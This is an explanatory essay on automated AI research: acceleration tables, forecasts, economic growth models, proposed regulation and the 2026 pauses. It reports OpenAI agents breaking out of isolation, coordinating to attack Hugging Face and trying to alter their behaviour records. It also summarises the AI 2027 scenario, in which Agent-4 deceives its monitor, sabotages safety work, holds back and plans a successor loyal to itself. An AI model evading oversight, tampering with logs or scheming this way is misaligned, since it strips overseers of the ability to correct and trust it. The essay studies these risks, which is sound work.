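| Progress in twelve months | 1 year's worth | 2.5 years' worth | 10 years' worth |
| Time between models, if each is as big a step as before | 4 months | 7 weeks | 12 days |
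| Useful life of a safety test built to last a year | 12 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| Progress contained in a three-month lead | 3 months' worth | 7.5 months' worth | 2.5 years' worth |

Few customers would want thirty major releases a year. At the highest pace, a company would more likely keep releasing three, each containing what used to be over three years of progress, and use the models in between only for its own work. This already happens to some extent. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. If the public gets each model three months after the company does, then with progress ten times faster, the public's idea of AI would lag by two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

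Safety tests have a similar problem, because people need time to build them. A team might spend three months on a test that is hard enough for models a year of progress ahead. At the old pace, the test is useful for nine months after the team finishes it. At 2.5 times the pace, it is useful for less than two months, and at ten times the pace, it becomes too easy about eight weeks before it is ready. The team could aim further ahead and have AI write many of the questions, but it can't speed up a test that requires watching how people use a model over several months.

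How a company's lead changes depends on its rivals' pace. If they speed up equally and stay three months behind, the gap in ability still grows, as in the last row of the table. If they stay at the old pace, a three-month lead grows to more than nine years' worth of progress after twelve months at the highest pace. Rivals would probably speed up somewhat, since staff move between companies and ideas leak. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis from May 2026 that found open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. But a company that keeps its best research model to itself gives its rivals less to copy.

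### What METR's forecasters expected

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, about a speed-up between these two. The participants were eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments but no special knowledge of AI. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow at three times its 2018 to 2024 pace over some two-year period before 2029.

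The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought companies were unlikely to add chips much faster than before, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so this result would remove most of the disagreement about speed. AI outperforming people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would hardly change the answers, because many of the forecasters already expected that by 2027.

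The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR chose four extreme events as rough signs of upheaval, among them a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each one less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the superforecasters' estimates remained far lower.

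Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people at most work, and they expected such AI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether a threefold acceleration implied AI that capable, and they thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such a large change in energy use.

The medians are weak evidence about the true odds because there were only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants' stated reasons are more useful because they show that people can agree about how fast AI improves and still disagree about how much the rest of the world would change.

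### Faster at mathematics than at medicine

AI could speed up while the rest of the world doesn't, and Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen, through narrow acceleration. They distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms and so feed back into AI research, from *broad* ones, which produce value in the wider economy but don't feed back into the research.

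Let S be the percentage by which algorithmic improvements arrive faster when efficiency is 1% higher. As before, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if S is above 1, but broad capabilities do so only if

S + q > 1

where q describes how the broad benefit of each further gain in efficiency changes as efficiency rises. If S is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress by 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). If q is −0.5, the same doubling cuts the broad benefit of the next gain by 29% (2^−0.5 ≈ 0.71). Broad progress then runs at 1.15 × 0.71, or about 81%, of its earlier pace. It slows down while algorithms accelerate.

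Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly cover much of mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's mix of tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. At the estimated ratio, a system that completes half of METR's 12-hour tasks would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take a programmer six working weeks.

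Feedback is slower in medicine. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients, with two spent on computer work and eight on laboratory work, trials and approval, making the computer work ten times faster brings the drug forward by less than two years. In management, the results are also hard to interpret. A firm that reorganises its sales department may wait two years for the results, and even then it can't know how the old department would have done. Even an AI system that thinks very quickly gets few clear lessons from such a decision.

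High test scores may therefore be a poor guide to what AI can do in jobs like these. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Similarly, AI might pass every business-school exam years before a company could safely let it run a department.

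One reply is that the gap between passing a test and being useful may shrink. Language models took roughly five years to get from that reading test to wide use at work. At ten times the pace, the same progress would take six months. This reply is convincing if better algorithms closed the gap, but much less so if AI first needs years of experience in real workplaces. Cunningham and colleagues also think that narrow gains could eventually help with work that is harder to check. For example, an AI system that plans long research projects has presumably learned something about planning. The reply fails for clinical trials, because most of the delay comes from waiting for patients' bodies to respond.

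A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous. Hacking is easy to check, since an attack either succeeds or fails. The computer scientist Dawn Song believes AI agents can already find and exploit real software flaws, which could make cyberattacks possible on a massive scale, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. People might then face much more capable hackers well before they had better medicine.

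### Inside an automated laboratory

At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. With ten times the research effort, a researcher might ask on Monday for a cheaper way to teach a model to use spreadsheets. By Friday, agents might have come up with forty methods, tried a dozen on small models and recommended one, but she would have time to read only three of their reports closely.

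Keeping up with experiments gets harder as their number grows. If a company's researchers used to follow half of its experiments in detail, and the company now runs ten times as many, they can follow only 5% in the same reading time. They depend on summaries for the rest, which AI also writes. If research instead moves ten times faster, a monthly meeting about research priorities has to cover as much progress as ten such meetings did before.

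Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to recognise them. An engineer who has debugged hundreds of training runs may see at once that a result is too good to be true, but someone who has only approved summaries probably won't. The loss would be hard to reverse, because a company that wanted to slow down and check its agents' work would by then have few people able to do it.

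Companies can use AI to watch AI, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their behaviour, which human overseers rely on. If such behaviour went unnoticed in systems doing research, it could affect the models they helped to build.

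The same labour could make AI safer. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one well-defined safety problem. A company can also choose to put a larger share of its workforce on safety. If a company had 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, AI might add the equivalent of 9,000 more. Assigning a third of the new total to safety would then increase its safety effort more than thirty-fold. But AI may help least with safety questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

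Protection outside the laboratory may also lag. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to move at similar speeds in computing, where AI can do both. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

### Institutions on a fixed calendar

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At ten times that speed, the same progress would take less than five months.

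In the 18 months it takes to draft, pass and bring a law into force, AI would make almost four years of progress in the slower version and 15 years of progress in the faster one. Any particular tests or abilities named in the law would probably be obsolete by then. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them when evidence shows they are needed.

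Governments can act quickly when an official already has the power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, late on a Friday afternoon, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the department cited undefined national security concerns. An order like this is faster than passing a law, but it gives companies and the public little chance to judge whether it makes sense.

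### Reports, inspectors and speed limits

Most proposals start with getting more information from AI companies, because the companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. This is one reason Toner and colleagues call automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. Chan and colleagues suggest that large developers report to governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how they split their spending between people and computing power, and which internal systems have caused incidents.

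Outside evaluators could check these reports. Chan and colleagues suggest testing models before a company uses them internally, or stationing evaluators inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants. In an essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei calls for a law along these lines. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and each release, and independent evaluators would get the same access as employees.

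Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily promised such access. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that evaluators aren't getting all of it, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also supports mandatory risk reports, but doubts that anyone can write rules that an unwilling company couldn't satisfy with an empty document.

Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before it lets a new frontier model work on making future models more capable, with an agency able to extend the period. Anthropic now waits 14 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

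A fixed wait slows a fast company more than a slow one. At ten times the old pace, the next model takes 12 days of research if each step is as big as before. If all research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would cut the pace to 4.6 times the old one, and a 60-day wait would cut it to 1.7 times. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working. If a company instead made each step larger, so that every model contained a year's worth of progress at the old pace, a 60-day wait would still allow 3.8 times the old pace. The rule might therefore encourage fewer and bigger jumps, which are harder to test for safety.

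OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered Amodei within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Such limits would require an agreed way to measure the difference, and tests that become too easy for AI within weeks wouldn't provide one.

Critics object that these rules would suit the companies proposing them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that frontier companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out competitors, and that nobody has explained how to control the regulator. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that the company's leaders sincerely believed what they said. But sincere people can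 still propose rules that help their own company, so the content of the rules matters more than the motive. Exempting small developers would answer part of the objection, but it wouldn't help a newcomer that reached the frontier. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except the one it favours.

The other main objection is that rivals won't slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Amodei replies that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that this lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of it. A wait after every model could use up all of it, unless export controls on chips held China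 back or it accepted a similar rule.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking the US government to help develop international tools for slowing automated AI research if it becomes necessary. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The Decoder reports that another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. But he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

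### The pauses of 2026

Two companies did pause some of their work unilaterally in 2026, though only for weeks. In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend monitoring, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

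Anthropic's delay was longer, at least six weeks, and didn't follow a specific incident. The company moved the main training run of its next model from November to January to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did before. Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which UA.News says will recover some of the lost time. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

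Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, because no outsider saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. The company's stock-market prospectus had also listed the delay as a risk in October, weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the pause had little effect on its current products.

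There is also no sign that investors punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count.

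These pauses show that a leading company will accept a delay of a few weeks when it chooses the terms. They are much weaker evidence that one would stop for long enough to lose its lead, or stop because someone else judged it necessary. That question may already matter in practice. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said in November that it would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

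## What would a world with a thousand times the AI research effort look like?

With a thousand times today's research effort, the field would have the equivalent of about 10 million expert researchers, nearly all of them AI systems. People would have at most 2.4 minutes for each piece of work that used to take a week. AI would therefore choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results, and hardly any step would wait for a person. AI would probably surpass human experts in many fields soon afterwards. It is much less clear how fast the rest of the world would change, because clinical trials, factories and parliaments can't speed up a thousandfold.

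### Effort and pace

At a thousand times today's pace, AI would make a year's worth of progress in about nine hours. Experiments and training runs take far too long for that pace to last, and software would soon run out of room to improve. Forethought guesses that the first AI able to automate AI research could still improve by 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates. At a thousand times the pace, it would make all of that progress in two to six days.

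In the simple economic model that Forethought uses, a thousandfold increase in research effort speeds up algorithmic progress by much less than a thousandfold. The model holds the number of chips fixed and gives labour and chips equal weight. Running n times as many AI researchers multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by n^0.3. Making each one think n times as fast multiplies it by n^0.5, because this adds no duplicated work.

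| How labour grows a thousandfold | Pace of algorithmic progress | Time for a year's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many researchers | 8 times | 46 days |
| 32 times as many, each 32 times as fast | 16 times | 23 days |
| The same number, each 1,000 times as fast | 32 times | 12 days |

If half of all progress comes from adding chips, and companies keep adding them at the usual rate, total progress would be about 4.5 to 16 times as fast. Forethought doubts that progress averaged over a year could reach 30 times the recent pace without a fundamentally new way of building AI.

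### More, faster and better AI workers

Even six years of progress in one year would transform the AI workforce. Forethought imagines a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress is a millionfold gain. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this might let the company run 1,000 times as many copies, which would be more capable and think four times as fast. The company would then have 30 million AI researchers thinking 120 times as fast as people. Each would surpass a top human expert by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one.

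This translation assumes that extra effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. The number of copies is easier to check. 80,000 Hours calculates that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year, so three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million. Greenblatt's thousandfold increase over six years implies nearly the same rate. But the rate depends heavily on the task. Chan and colleagues cite research in which the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though cheaper hardware caused some of the fall.

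The gain in ability is much harder to check, since researchers have no agreed scale for how much more capable one mind is than another. Past progress is a rough guide. Going from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first ChatGPT took three years, and reaching o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, took another three. A similar leap from a top expert's ability would presumably produce something well beyond any expert, but nobody has seen such a system.

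### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds such a workforce.

In March 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's AI becomes better at coding than any person. The company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, which is as much labour as 1.5 million coders. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and the AI is still poor at deciding what to study. By June, the speedup is tenfold. When people suggest an experiment, the AI often replies with a report on a test it ran three weeks ago. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, at 50 times human thinking speed.

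These copies do the work of at least 15 million people, or 1,500 times the 10,000 researchers in the field today. OpenBrain's algorithms now improve 50 times as fast as they would without AI. This speedup is larger than Forethought's model would predict from the copies' number and speed alone, but Agent-4 also has better judgement than human researchers, which the model's simple formula leaves out.

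AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story with events and put the pace of real progress at about 65% of what the group had predicted. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group had raised this to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. The group thinks its section on early 2026, which was about AI taking over coding, was very accurate, and its section on mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as it knows, China hasn't merged its AI projects into one, and security at American AI companies is weaker than it predicted. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although it now doubts that it chose a good survey to measure this.

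The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves. More importantly, the grades cover the easier part of the forecast. *AI 2027* said at the time that its predictions up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the rest, because AI doesn't speed up its own development very much before then. AI's contribution to research is also one of the measures on which progress is furthest behind the forecast. The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, since most of the team expected things to take longer.

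### From AI research to other sciences

The case for a transformed world is that AI good enough to do AI research would soon be good enough to do other research. 80,000 Hours argues that if hundreds of millions of AI systems became as productive as the world's 10 million or so scientists, technology would almost certainly advance faster, even with many other bottlenecks. It cites an estimate from Forethought that 100 years of technological progress could happen in less than ten. That would be like making all the discoveries of the 20th century, from quantum physics and penicillin to computers and satellites, between 1900 and 1910.

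Mathematics and theory could speed up first, because they need no laboratory. In other fields, better thinking can replace some experiments. A chemist who can test only 50 compounds gets much further if AI picks the most promising 50 out of a million. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and perhaps also factories that assemble products atom by atom.

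There is little direct evidence yet. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't, with no loss of quality. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, just as more code hasn't led to much more finished software.

### Work that needs hands, and changes that take decades

Much research takes more than thinking. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that an official US survey lists for medical scientists, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. If each task took the same amount of time and AI did those six instantly, medical research would be 1.75 times as fast.

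Epoch AI's list probably understates what AI can do now. For example, it classes planning and directing studies as beyond pure reasoning, but AI agents already plan and run experiments in AI research. The physical tasks remain, however, and cell cultures still take time to grow and patients to recover. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, building supply chains and complying with regulation take time.

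Epoch AI also argues that most of AI's value will come from work other than research. It estimates that research and development accounts for only 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that did it, and the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A company with capable AI would therefore usually earn more by having it do ordinary jobs. Epoch AI still thinks that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But it expects AI to automate much of the rest of the economy first, because doing all of a researcher's job takes so many different skills.

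Early evidence from AI research itself goes against Epoch AI's prediction. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses in American payroll data. The prediction looks stronger for sciences that need laboratories.

New technologies have also spread slowly in the past. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as American industry's main source of power until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Steam added only 0.2% a year to productivity for 20 years in the mid-19th century, and 0.38% a year for the next 20.

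People who call AI a "normal technology" expect a similar path. They think AI may eventually matter as much as electricity but will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, named after this view, predicts that slow tasks will hold back research in a similar way.

80,000 Hours replies that digital workers could spread faster than earlier technologies because they could take over existing jobs, whereas electricity required new equipment. Programmers did adopt AI within a few years, and around 90% of them use it. But it seems to have raised the world's software output by only about a quarter, which supports the view that change will be slower.

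### When would economic growth explode?

Economists often call growth explosive when the economy grows by at least 20% or 30% a year. A simple model shows why it doesn't do so today:

output = capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

Capital here means machines and buildings. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 32%, because each worker can use only so many machines. If robots can do the workers' jobs, the country can double both its labor and its capital by building more robots and machines, and output doubles as well.

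Suppose $100 worth of robots and other machines produces $80 worth of goods a year. Their owners spend $40 of that on more of them, and $10 worth wears out. The stock therefore grows by 30% a year, and at that rate the economy doubles in less than three years. 80,000 Hours reports that Epoch AI's models give growth of about 30% a year if a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. If AI also keeps inventing better robots, each $100 worth produces more every year and growth accelerates.

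Explosive growth depends on AI that can replace people in nearly all work, including physical work. Without robots, 80,000 Hours expects the boom to fade once extra thinking is no longer worth paying for, perhaps when everyone already has 100 experts checking every small decision. Robots could come quickly if governments and companies made them a priority. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might instead produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots.

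The work that people still have to do can stop explosive growth. If the economy needs a fixed mix of tasks and people must do 20% of the work, output can't grow more than fivefold, even with unlimited AI and robots for the rest. Reaching that limit over 20 years would mean very fast growth, about 8% a year, but growth would then stop. Inference Magazine describes how this pattern, which economists call the Baumol effect, has already changed the economy. As machines took over farming, agriculture shrank from 90% of output to 0.8%, and spending moved to things that are hard to automate, such as healthcare and education.

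Humans may keep doing some of the remaining work because the law requires it or because people prefer it. Somebody has to be liable for a medical decision, and many patients want a doctor who cares about them. Partly for these reasons, Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3% to 9% a year to growth in the near future, probably closer to 3%. That forecast predates the agents that now write most of the code at AI companies. It is still far above what most economists expect, and it doesn't assume explosive growth.

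Even if AI could do every task, economic growth might not explode. Inference Magazine cites one report that gives growth above 30% a year a one-in-three chance in that case, and a paper by Epoch AI researchers that gives it about an even chance. Robot factories need metal, energy and chips, and they take time to build. Many economists remain sceptical because they assume AI will help human workers instead of replacing them. 80,000 Hours thinks this assumption explains most of the disagreement, and the simple model supports that. Epoch AI, despite its doubts about automated research, thinks broad automation could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today.

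### How people could lose control

*AI 2027* tells a story of how AI could come to pursue goals its developers never chose. OpenBrain, a fictional company, trains its AI to succeed at difficult tasks and to be honest. Researchers can check the AI's answers to well-defined questions about machine learning, so it learns to answer those truthfully. On other questions, they can't tell a true answer from one that only looks true, so the training rewards both. One of the company's AIs, Agent-4, ends up caring about success at research and treating OpenBrain's rules as an obstacle. It then plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company.

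By this time people can't supervise the work closely. They already needed several days to check one day of work by the previous system, Agent-3. They use Agent-3 to watch Agent-4, which can predict what Agent-3 will approve. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. When safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, the company's leaders hesitate to switch it off because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

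Parts of this have happened on a small scale. In the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained internet access without permission. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers, in networks that are hard to shut down, and that in the most extreme case humanity could die out. The attack shows that agents can get round their restrictions together, but not that they would have lasting goals of their own like Agent-4's.

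The story also depends on people being unable to read Agent-4's thoughts. Today's models do much of their reasoning in ordinary text, which researchers can inspect. OpenBrain's AI instead passes long lists of numbers to itself, and each list can hold more than 1,000 times as much information as a word. AI 2027 says that if AI were still reasoning mostly in honest English when it automated AI research, people would notice bad goals much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic.

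Developers have other ways to catch a deceptive system. They can erase its memory and ask it to judge the same plan twice, first as the company's own and then as a competitor's, to see whether its verdict changes. They can also add random noise to its internal calculations, which usually makes a model worse. If Agent-4 gets better at safety research with noise, it may have been holding back. In the story the test works, but the result is too ambiguous to persuade the company's leaders. AI could also help invent better tests sooner, and society would have more time to use them if AI surpassed people in a few narrow fields long before it surpassed them in general.

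### How power could concentrate

AI that always obeyed its owners would create a different danger, because they could use it to seize power. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, companies, branches of government and other states can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. Someone who wants to seize power today also needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, their refusal would matter much less. People with secret access to the best AI could also use it to persuade important decision-makers.

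80,000 Hours thinks a single company could have 10 or 100 times the intellectual power of today's entire scientific community. Even if AI does what its developers want, Astral Codex Ten expects power to end up by default with fewer than a hundred technology executives and members of the US executive branch. This group would be too divided to act as a single dictator, but the result would still resemble feudalism.

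The same problem arises between countries. If one country's algorithms improve 50 times as fast as today, it makes more than eight years of progress at today's pace in two months. It might gain a decisive military advantage from this, for example in cyberspace. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to act first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a case in which the United States is three months ahead, and China must decide whether to accept defeat or attack American data centres. The same fear could also lead both sides to agree on a joint project.

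If AI capabilities spread quickly, no company or country would stay far ahead, and power would be less concentrated. But rapid spread would also give dangerous abilities to more people. In *AI 2027*, testers find that a cheaper public model could guide amateurs through making a biological weapon if someone stole and retrained the model. Spreading capabilities is therefore safest in areas where they help defenders more than attackers, or where defences are already in place.

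AI could also take over some of the restraint that people now provide. If a government's AI systems refuse to break the law, they would obstruct a coup as soldiers do when they refuse to fire. This works only if the people in charge can't secretly retrain the systems or replace them with more obedient ones.

### What would appear well below a thousand

Loss of control and concentration of power could both happen with far less than a thousand times the research effort. Agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, when people still directed most AI research. At ten times the effort, researchers would have to rely on AI for most of what they know about their own experiments. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's model when AI has only tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, because the US and Chinese governments can already see where AI is heading.

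Explosive economic growth doesn't require a thousand-fold increase in research effort either. 80,000 Hours describes a slower path, favoured by many economists, in which growing supplies of chips and robots transform the economy over 5 to 20 years with little help from automated AI research. Conversely, a company whose AI was excellent at research could have a thousand times today's research effort while the wider economy looked much as it does now, if nobody had yet built the robots.

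The full thousandfold increase matters most for how quickly AI could improve on fixed hardware. A company would probably need close to a thousand times today's research labour to go from AI that matches the best researchers to AI far beyond them within months, without waiting for more chips. It would also need AI that could do nearly all the research tasks, including deciding what to study.

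## When do forecasters expect such speed-ups, and how would they be recognised?

Published forecasts for when AI will take over its own development range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Much of this spread exists because forecasters are predicting different events. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to replace an AI company's programmers in 2028 but not to match good professionals in every office job until 2045.

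### What each forecast predicts

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company might still employ those engineers at that point, since the definition only concerns which of the two it would give up if it had to choose.

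Chan and colleagues report that, according to some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI will complete whole AI research projects that take people months. A person might still choose the project and judge the result.

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions, unlike the automated research intern that OpenAI says it already has. OpenAI says humans would still supervise it.

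In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028, as Cunningham and colleagues report. He put the chance at about 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes his description of a future in which each version of Claude builds the next "without human involvement".

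Clark's forecast is about what AI could do, which may differ from what companies let it do. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research *automatable* once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers make for the same cost. A company might keep employing people after that because regulations require it to or because it is slow to change.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about general AI, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100.

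| Event | Forecast | Which of the three factors it might bring |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), as of April 2026 | Twice the world's software, if most firms adopt it |
| AI completes months-long research projects | Mid-2028, if the trend since 2024 continues | Ten times the research effort |
| Automated researcher | March 2028, a company target | Ten times the research effort |
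| AI able to build its successor | 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Up to a thousand times the research effort, with enough chips |
| General AI | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 | All three, if companies use it widely |

The last column is a rough guide. An automated coder wouldn't by itself multiply AI research effort by ten, because coding is only part of the work. AI that could build its successor would remove the limit set by tasks that only people can do, but the company would still need enough chips to run millions of copies. None of these forecasts gives a date for a thousandfold increase.

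One of Anthropic's scenarios is close to this, also without a date. In it, people still set research directions and judge results, but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000, a multiplier of 100 to 1,000. At the upper end, people would have so little time for each piece of work that it is hard to see how they could judge much of it.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap of about 20 years between Clark's forecast and that of the institute's panel. AI could automate AI research while remaining worse than a good lawyer or architect, but someone who expects a rapid acceleration would expect AI to catch up with them soon afterwards. Anyone who accepts both forecasts has to believe that automated AI research would take decades to produce AI that is good at everything else.

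### From hours to months

Most forecasts of when AI will automate research projects extrapolate METR's time horizon. Forecasters take a recent model's horizon, count the doublings needed to reach the length of a research project, and multiply that number by the time each doubling takes.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A three-month project takes roughly 500 working hours, so the horizon would have to double about 5.4 times (log₂(500/12)) to reach that length. Anthropic reports that horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every four. At four months per doubling, AI would complete half of such projects after 21 or 22 months, in late 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would reach that point after about 38 months, in spring 2029.

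An AI that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a researcher. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* reported in March 2026 that the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of Opus 4.6's horizon at 50%. If that ratio stays the same, reaching 80% success on tasks of any given length takes 3.4 more doublings of the horizon than reaching 50%.

| Time per doubling | AI completes 50% of three-month projects | AI completes 80% |
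|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |

Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about three months, based on the trend since 2024. If that trend continues, the 50% horizon would reach almost four years of work by mid-2028, and the 80% horizon would reach four or five months. Their claim about months-long projects would therefore hold at an 80% success rate too.

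The tenfold ratio also shows that failure depends on more than a task's length. If an AI had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32). The real gap is much wider, so models must be failing at some short tasks while succeeding at some long ones. An AI whose horizon looks long enough for a project could still fail if the project contains one of those short tasks.

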